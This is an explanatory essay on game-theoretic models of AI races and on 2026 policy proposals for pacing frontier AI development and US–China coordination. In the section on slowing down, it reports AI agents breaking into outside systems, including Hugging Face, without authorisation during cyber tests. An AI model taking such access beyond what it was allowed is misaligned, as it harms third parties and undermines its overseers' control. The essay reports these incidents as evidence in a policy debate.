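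The benefit of a lead also depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop this assumption and let a state that is behind use a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is intense, it may use the technology while still behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, summarise an earlier version of the same work, in which a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A government therefore has less reason to want a very large lead if it expects a rival that falls far behind to gamble.

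Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out regulation, but it is easy to add. The next table adds a legal minimum safety level and keeps the lead at 0.3 and enmity at 1.

| Law | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both teams at least 0.5 | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader at least 0.5 | Laggard | Just under 0.2 | About 80% |
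| Only the leader at least 0.8 | Laggard | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |

A law that covers both teams produces more safety than it requires. With a minimum of 0.5, the laggard can't go any lower, so the leader can go up to 0.8 and still win. If the law covers only the leader, the same minimum makes the world less safe than no law at all, which is roughly what Senator Cruz fears from domestic rules. A stricter domestic law slows the leader so much that the laggard can win while taking more precautions than the leader would have taken without the law. The risk of disaster falls, but the rival wins, and at enmity 1 the leader's government considers that just as bad as a disaster. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the last row and still disagree about the law, depending on how much they fear the rival winning compared with a disaster.

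### When a rule does harm

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and co-authors use a different model and conclude that regulation helps in some races and does harm in others. In the model, teams must complete a number of steps to dominate a field. Safe teams bear an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe teams, which risk a setback.

Suppose a race is so short that only the final prize matters, and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but lose the prize if they suffer a setback. If every team cuts corners, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, so the teams as a group gain as long as the chance of a setback is below one in three. But each team has an incentive to cut corners at much higher risks, because an unsafe team can take the whole prize from a safe rival instead of half, and a safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to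 be safe or unsafe will cut corners as long as the chance of a setback is below about 78%.

A safety rule therefore helps when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, because it makes teams do what leaves them all better off. Below that range, the rule slows down work that everyone gains from, and above it, teams choose safety without a rule. The boundaries shift in longer races, where teams' earnings and safety costs during the race also matter.

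These results depend on the assumption that a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. That might be true when a chatbot embarrasses the company that made it, but an engineered pandemic would hurt many other people. If each setback also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, society would gain from unsafe development only when the chance of a setback was below about 3%. Much of the case against early regulation therefore depends on who would suffer from a setback.

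### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

One might expect developers to behave more sensibly when they know how their rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues found that they often don't. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, where a higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. They then compared teams that know nothing (not even their own capability), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

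| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are closely matched. The one advantage of full knowledge is that a clearly beaten team can stop competing, and in the first row this outweighs the danger of close races.

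Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. With a maximum capability of 1, enmity of 1 and full knowledge, that chance rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Emery-Xu and colleagues question another assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. In research, luck can put a weaker team first. They add a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 82% when it is 5 and 95% when it is 10.

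This changes the result about information. In the main example, a race in which both states know each other's capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous if it is above that. Two states that know they are close gain little from cutting corners when luck matters a great deal, because it would hardly change their chances, but they have a strong incentive to do so when a tiny lead decides the race.

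Whether publishing AI capabilities is dangerous therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is. Someone who thinks the first company to build AGI will dominate for good sees the race as very decisive. The foreign policy experts who expect dozens of frontier developers by 2035 seem to see it as less decisive, so they should worry less about disclosure.

A race can also become more decisive over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how, in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their main results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily to build one quickly. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would do the most good early on and could become harmful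 near the end of the race.

Their other historical cases suggest that information can either prevent a race or intensify one. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own arsenal quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close contest and led the United States to speed up its delayed satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases don't test the model. The researchers also concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

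### Disclosing capabilities and disclosing safety practice

Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 mainly cover safety practices, and disclosing these has a different effect from disclosing who is ahead.

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 and still win if the laggard can prove that it will keep its own at 0.5. A law that covered both teams would have the same effect. But if only the leader makes such a promise and reveals a safety level of 0.8, the laggard learns that it can win with just under 0.5. Disclosing safety practice therefore helps most when both sides do it and outsiders can check that they keep their word. SB 53 partly achieves this by requiring large developers to follow the plans they publish, but it does little to reassure a company about rivals the law does not cover.

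In practice the two kinds of disclosure overlap. A report that a model can help design a biological weapon is a safety finding, but rivals also learn from it what the model can do. A government could partly avoid this by collecting the detailed results confidentially and publishing only the company's safety procedures. The public would then have to trust the government to read the results properly.

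The warning about capability disclosure comes from models in which each side chooses only once. Real developers can watch one another and change course, so knowledge of capabilities can also help them detect a rival that has quietly sped up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI model gets ahead of safety research. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves so that neither gets ahead of it.

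Which of these outcomes is stable depends on the risk, the profits and the speed of safety research. In a simple version, the risk is constant once an AI model gets ahead of safety research, and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's progress does. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, then with Fudenberg and Koh's profit figures, only racing is stable when the disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, only pacing is stable when it is above 1, and either can happen in between. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed, these boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a disaster rate of 0.3, faster safety research would therefore turn a race into a mutual slowdown without any regulation. Companies pace themselves in this model only because a disaster would end their own profits.

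Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a company can hide a new model for six months before releasing it, and that safety research and its rival both move at half speed. The company could secretly go at full speed and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, pacing can be sustained only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. This argument supports disclosing capabilities, at least to a trusted third party, provided that rivals can respond to what they learn.

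Even then, more transparency isn't always better. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each company decides when to stop development for good, but can't be sure that its rival would ever stop. In one example, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the willing companies can still stop together at the start. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. Below 0.6 units, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

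News that arrives fairly quickly does harm because it gives each company a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. A company can safely stop first and count on a willing rival to follow only when news is very fast. A law that makes companies disclose what they did last year might therefore achieve less than its supporters hope, and continuous monitoring might achieve much more. The exact figures depend on invented parameters, but the result depends mainly on distrust. When companies are sure that their rival is rational, faster news makes it easier to stop.

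### Why self-interest can lead to a race or a moratorium

An example with invented numbers shows how researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same race. Two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Keeping today's balance is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth 3, losing it is worth 0.5 and a disaster is worth 0. If either country races, a disaster happens with probability q. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

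| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − q) |
| Country races | 3 × (1 − q) | 1.75 × (1 − q) |

If the rival races, the country does better by racing too, because stopping wouldn't prevent the disaster. This holds for any q short of certain disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that when players lose a lot by coming second and everyone shares the catastrophe, they may race as if the danger did not exist, regardless of its size. This goes against the common intuition that a big enough threat will eventually make everyone careful.

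If the rival stops, however, racing alone is worth more than today's balance only when the chance of disaster (q) is below 67%. Above that, neither country wants to break a moratorium it expects the other to keep. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which it cites, calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

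The 67% threshold follows from the assumption that winning is worth three times as much as today's balance. If winning were worth only 1.2 times as much, the threshold would drop to 17%. People who expect winning to bring lasting dominance will therefore need far more evidence of danger before they favour a moratorium than people who expect a modest advantage.

At a 50% chance of disaster, both countries would be better off if neither raced, since a joint race is worth only 0.875 to each. But each would still gain by racing alone, which is worth 1.5, so a moratorium would need penalties as well as trust. If the chance of disaster were above 67%, trust would be enough, and governments would mainly need to reassure each other that they had stopped.

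Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. Above a certain market size, companies race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them, because their rivals would take the same gamble if they stayed out.

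Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this also raises the danger depends on whether the industry is above or below that market size. A government that helps its AI companies with money or chips could therefore make AGI either safer or more dangerous. The model's remedies include mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer, though each helps only in some conditions. Mergers conflict with ordinary competition policy, which tries to stop companies from merging into a monopoly. The result on fragmentation depends on the industry having a fixed pool of resources, so that using more for speed leaves less for safety.

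### How fast to go without a rival

Even without rivals, people would have to decide how much danger to accept for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show which factors matter most to the decision.

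Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. At a 2% chance the loss is 12%, and society should not use it at all. The break-even point is just under 1.7%, well within the range of expert estimates.

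If the risk is 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. People move toward that point as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they reach it depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
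|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A small change in values can therefore matter as much as a large change in forecasts. Differences in values may explain some of the gap between the security practitioners' risk thresholds. Jones's model also implies that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because they gain more from extra consumption.

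With a risk aversion of 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. If risk aversion is 2, today's average American is at six-sevenths of that limit, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. Jones finds an important exception if AI also helps people live longer. That benefit is measured in years of life, as the danger is, and doesn't shrink as people get richer, so a very cautious society might accept large risks.

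A separate argument for going slowly is that some harm can't be undone. Jones cites a 2023 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which it can be better to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 this year but has a 20% chance of proving harmful, and a year of testing would reveal whether it is. If the harm would be permanent and amount to 100, the expected loss from adopting now is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so it is better to wait. If a recall could limit the harm to 20, the expected loss is only 4, so it is better to go ahead.

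Waiting is worthwhile here only because testing reveals the harm. If people could discover it only by using the system, they would lose 10 by waiting a year and learn nothing. The Clark Center's economists disagreed on much the same point. The argument also supports different speeds for different uses, because a hospital can withdraw a scheduling tool that works badly, but nobody can recall a model after its developer releases it for public download.

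Jones's calculation assumes that the decision-maker can stop both the growth and the danger, but no single country can do both. Suppose the annual risk is 2%, which is high enough that the world as a whole should stop, but one country's withdrawal would remove only a quarter of that risk. That country would give up 10% growth to avoid a 0.5% risk, which is equivalent to only 3% of its consumption, so it would carry on. If every country reasons this way, none stops, even though they would all be better off if they stopped together.

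## The public arguments for keeping the lead and for slowing down

Politicians and company executives argue in public about the same dilemma, in which a country that slows down may gain little safety if its rivals carry on. Those who put a competitive edge first usually assume that AI will give the leading country decisive power, that a rival would use that power worse, that rules slow the leader down, and that the rival will not stop. Someone who is 80% sure of each of these four premises, and thinks they are independent, should be only 41% sure that all of them are true. That can still be enough to act on, because few governments would accept even a one in five chance of falling under a hostile country's control. Advocates of a slowdown reason similarly about a small chance of catastrophe.

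### The case for the lead, premise by premise

President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI takes over much of the work of AI research. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead when its models make its research five times faster. By the time a rival reaches that point, the company will have made 35 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

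Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the same acceleration as his first reason for slowing down, because companies may not be able to understand or control models that improve so quickly. Evidence that a lead would be decisive is therefore often also a reason to think that racing for it is dangerous.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that China's Communist Party views AI as a way to control people, and he recommended Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." Amodei wants much more regulation than Andreessen does, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

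Both men could be right about China and still be wrong to favour a race, because a government can only use an AI that it controls. Suppose racing raises the United States' chance of finishing first from 60% to 80%, but also raises the chance of a disaster for everyone from 5% to 20%. If an American success is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a Chinese success 0.4, racing slightly lowers the expected value, from 0.72 to 0.70. If a Chinese success is worth only 0.2, racing raises it from 0.65 to 0.67. The choice therefore depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be, which slogans about winning leave out.

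On the third premise, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American office that issues driving licences and is known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but partly because everyone who sells in their home market has to follow the same rules. A Chinese company would have to pass an American safety test to sell to Americans, but the Chinese army would not have to pass one. Kahn's reply is therefore more convincing about commercial leadership than about military leadership.

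China's own rules may be a better reply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, calls them the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and argues that they did not dramatically slow innovation. Chinese regulators wrote the early rules to control information online, so they are weak evidence of how much a demanding test for dangerous capabilities would slow developers. Even a less dramatic delay can also matter when the lead is seven months. But the lead changes only by the difference between the two countries' delays. If American tests take three months and Chinese tests take two, the lead shrinks by one month.

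The economist Christian Catalini expressed the fourth premise by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* lists this first among the objections to a slowdown. Amodei used to agree. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. However, a country that refuses to stop alone might stop if its rival does too, and the main proposals for a slowdown depend on that possibility.

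Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suggests that American AI companies face more pressure to move quickly from one another than from China. If she is right, a rule binding all of them would relieve much of that pressure even if China carried on as before.

Some of the president's own supporters also reject the strongest version of the fourth premise. Salvador (2026) wrote *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* in May for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The piece welcomes Trump's talks with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping about joint guardrails on AI in areas such as biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Salvador credits Trump's leadership for the talks, and so evidently sees no contradiction between leading and reaching an agreement.

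Only the third premise counts against domestic safety rules. The other three support keeping advanced chips away from rivals, which is compatible with strict regulation at home. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition, though it gives up revenue by refusing to serve companies with Chinese majority owners.

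Some people who want the United States to stay ahead would not restrict access to its technology. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country needs more open-source models to counter China, whose cheaper open models have gained users around the world. Chinese companies could also download the American models, so his policy might trade some of the US lead in capability for a larger lead in adoption.

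### The case for slowing down

Advocates of a slowdown argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. In July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei accepts that the agents hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

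OpenAI was not the only company to have such an incident. Anthropic disclosed in September that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but weaker evidence for Amodei's timetable, which depends on how fast the agents' abilities grow.

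Slower development helps only if someone uses the extra time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models have faults that researchers can study directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

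Legislators also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that over four years, models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The slowness of legislatures is a reason to slow AI down, but John Bailey also cites it as a reason to start with transparency.

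Another argument for slowing down is that some mistakes are irreversible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, writes that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a 90% chance or more, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, it would close immediately. The comparison is persuasive about the size of the danger but less so about the remedy, because a city can remove the danger by closing its bridge, whereas other countries' AI projects could still kill Americans if the United States shut down its own.

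Another argument is that even the winner of an AI race cannot escape the risk. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, fears that in an international race to the bottom "no nation will win". This is most convincing for dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered virus or an AI that nobody controls. It is much less convincing for mass surveillance, blackmail or military defeat, where the leading country would be safer. Someone who mostly fears those dangers can agree with Carroll about the cross-border ones and still want to stay ahead.

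### Three proposals from 2026

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released a proposal called Plan A. Later that month, on 28 July, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Amodei published his own plan in September. Plan A is the most ambitious of the three proposals.

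| Proposal | Main request | Who has to act | When development slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Technical and governance tools for controlling the pace | US government, with other countries | Only if governments or companies later decide it should |
| Plan A | A joint US–Chinese regulatory regime | Both governments | Once they agree, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies, limits among democracies, then global coordination | Companies, then governments | As soon as democracies coordinate |

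The staff letter's signatories ask for the least. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reprints the full text and reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

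In an early count, 1,095 of roughly 26,000 staff at three companies had signed, or about 4%. That included 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind. Like those on the economists' letter, the signatures are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks, but they show that some of the people with the most to gain from fast development want a way to slow it.

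The signatories' comments show that they didn't need to agree on much to sign. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, says people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Their colleague Jason Wolfe would start with transparency, because the public can't decide how fast AI should develop without knowing what companies are doing. He adds that transparency alone "won't solve an international race". Soares criticised the letter for its vague references to "emerging risks" and its hopeful opening. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and sensible because it allowed people with different beliefs to sign. For the same reason, the 1,224 signatures don't show that everyone who signed would put safety first.

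Critics also questioned the signers' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company leaders who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web reports the suspicion that large companies support safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. This suspicion has some force against rules with high fixed costs, since a $10 million safety test would be trivial for a company that spends billions on its models but could ruin a start-up. But the letter contains no request for such a rule, and a government could limit its rules to developers above a certain size, as California did.

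Sinofsky is right that a company can slow down by itself. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) gives the counterargument that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A company that waited three months might lose customers and staff to rivals whose models were no safer, so the world would gain little from the delay. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it does not excuse a company from taking the precautions it can. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic formally paused after the letter.

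### Plan A and the problem of checking

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), relies on a deal with China from the start. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin. In his summary, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while the race continues, but analysts warn that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone. Sacks or Catalini might give the same warning, but they treat it as a reason to keep going, while the AI Futures Project treats it as a reason to negotiate.

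Such a deal would need checks that do not depend on trust. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026). It would limit how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model, and governments would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.

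Large chip clusters are easier to find than research ideas, so the limit on computing is probably the easier half to enforce. But it would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could do with one-eighth of the limit what once took all of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such progress could make their proposed agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist, but they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today.

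The AI Futures Project wants research under Plan A to be radically transparent, which would make cheating easier to spot. But a published method is also available to any country or criminal group outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research instead, so that fewer people learn how to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then find it harder to tell whether a secret laboratory was breaking the rules. Transparency between the two governments might be a compromise, with inspectors seeing details that the public does not.

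Much of the equipment for these checks still has to be built and tested. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop it, prize competitions, and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. The lack of proven tools is a strong objection to relying on a treaty now, but not to the staff letter, whose signatories are asking for those tools. Governments that wait until they want a treaty to start building the tools may need several more years.

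### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and his plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors already work in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with the evaluators by November.

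Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Amodei wants government support for this because competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, could obstruct it. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they are willing and outsiders can verify compliance.

The size of the lead limits how much the democracies could slow down on their own. The Global Times article cites a Reuters report that Amodei would limit their slowdown to what preserves the American lead over China. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies would catch up after 14 months, during which the Americans would make seven months' worth of progress. The slowdown would give the Americans seven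 extra months for safety work, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, and would use up the whole lead.

Chip controls could extend the lead. If they held Chinese companies to three-quarters of full speed, the lead would last 28 months and give 14 months of extra time. Chinese companies might also slow down because the Americans had, since Anthropic says they rely partly on copying American models. All these speeds are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei combines a slowdown with tighter controls. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. The controls that make the second step feasible could also make the third harder, because China has little reason to cooperate with a plan designed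 to keep it behind.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and pacing the frontier. The last two would limit development. A legislator could adopt the first three without deciding how fast AI should progress, and the information they produce would help with that decision later.

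### What delay would cost, and doubts about the danger

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a one-year delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths. The same delay would prevent as many deaths on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by one percentage point. People who think a year of safety research would reduce the risk by less than that have a humane reason to oppose the delay.

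This comparison probably overstates the harm from a slowdown at the frontier, because doctors and scientists could keep finding new uses for existing models. Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. But he and Amodei would slow AI by very different amounts. Kokotajlo's group would delay superintelligence until 2040, so any cure that only a superintelligence could find would arrive much later.

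Other critics doubt the danger is large enough to justify any of this. Trump described the critics of AI as "very negative forces" and said their scenarios will not happen. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", even though his chief scientist had signed the staff letter. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less certainty about how much this would accelerate AI's capabilities or cause severe harm. It still recommends some preparation.

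The doubts count most against Plan A, which would cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. They count much less against the staff letter, because a country that buys $1 billion of verification tools it never needs loses only that money, while the loss from lacking tools it does need could be many thousands of times larger. A sceptic who sees only a 1% chance of severe danger could still support the letter, provided the tools would have a reasonable chance of working.

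### The exchange of September 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, though he also said guardrails were necessary. House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly acknowledged a need for safety measures to prevent AI from running out of control, but he said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and called losing the edge to China a national security threat.

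Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times went further and called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to how he proposed to treat China. In the published remarks, Guo neither refused a slowdown on equal terms nor offered one. The exchange is therefore good evidence that China will not welcome a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls, but it does not prove that China will never slow down.

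Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times criticised the idea of a race. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said that American worries about China were pushing safety and long-term risks aside. He warned that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to write, and said that governance should not be used to "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said that the United States could not hold back China's progress, and that China was developing AI and governing it at the same time.

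A state newspaper chose these experts, so they can't represent all Chinese opinion. Their argument also suits China, which is behind, because common rules that left it free to catch up would help it more than the United States. That does not make the argument wrong, and American advocates of chip controls have an interest in theirs too. Neither Xin nor Ma proposed that Chinese companies should slow down, and Ma's confidence in China's progress will do little to reassure Americans who want to know whether China would wait.

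Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, sounded more open to a deal. He told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be almost impossible but also unnecessary at this stage. In her view, Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give their officials political space to do more.

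Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed at their summit to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. According to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

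An incident channel between two governments is closer to transparency than to safety regulation. If an AI agent based in one country attacked the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain, before the other side retaliated, that nobody had ordered the attack. That could prevent a war without either country having to slow down or give up any of its lead. But the channel would not stop either country from building such an agent, and it is useful only if each government believes what the other tells it.

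At home, Trump chose voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September he and the leaders of six American technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By 2 October, Trump was rejecting calls to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety despite the progress at the summit, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

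These decisions are consistent if Trump objects mainly to anything that would slow American companies. The incident channel and the voluntary accord delay them little, whereas joint limits with China would delay them more. Amodei welcomed the channel and said the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The two men therefore disagree less about transparency than about speed. A company could let evaluators in under either approach, but if the arrangement were voluntary, it could also ask them to leave.

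### Whether the choice is a false one

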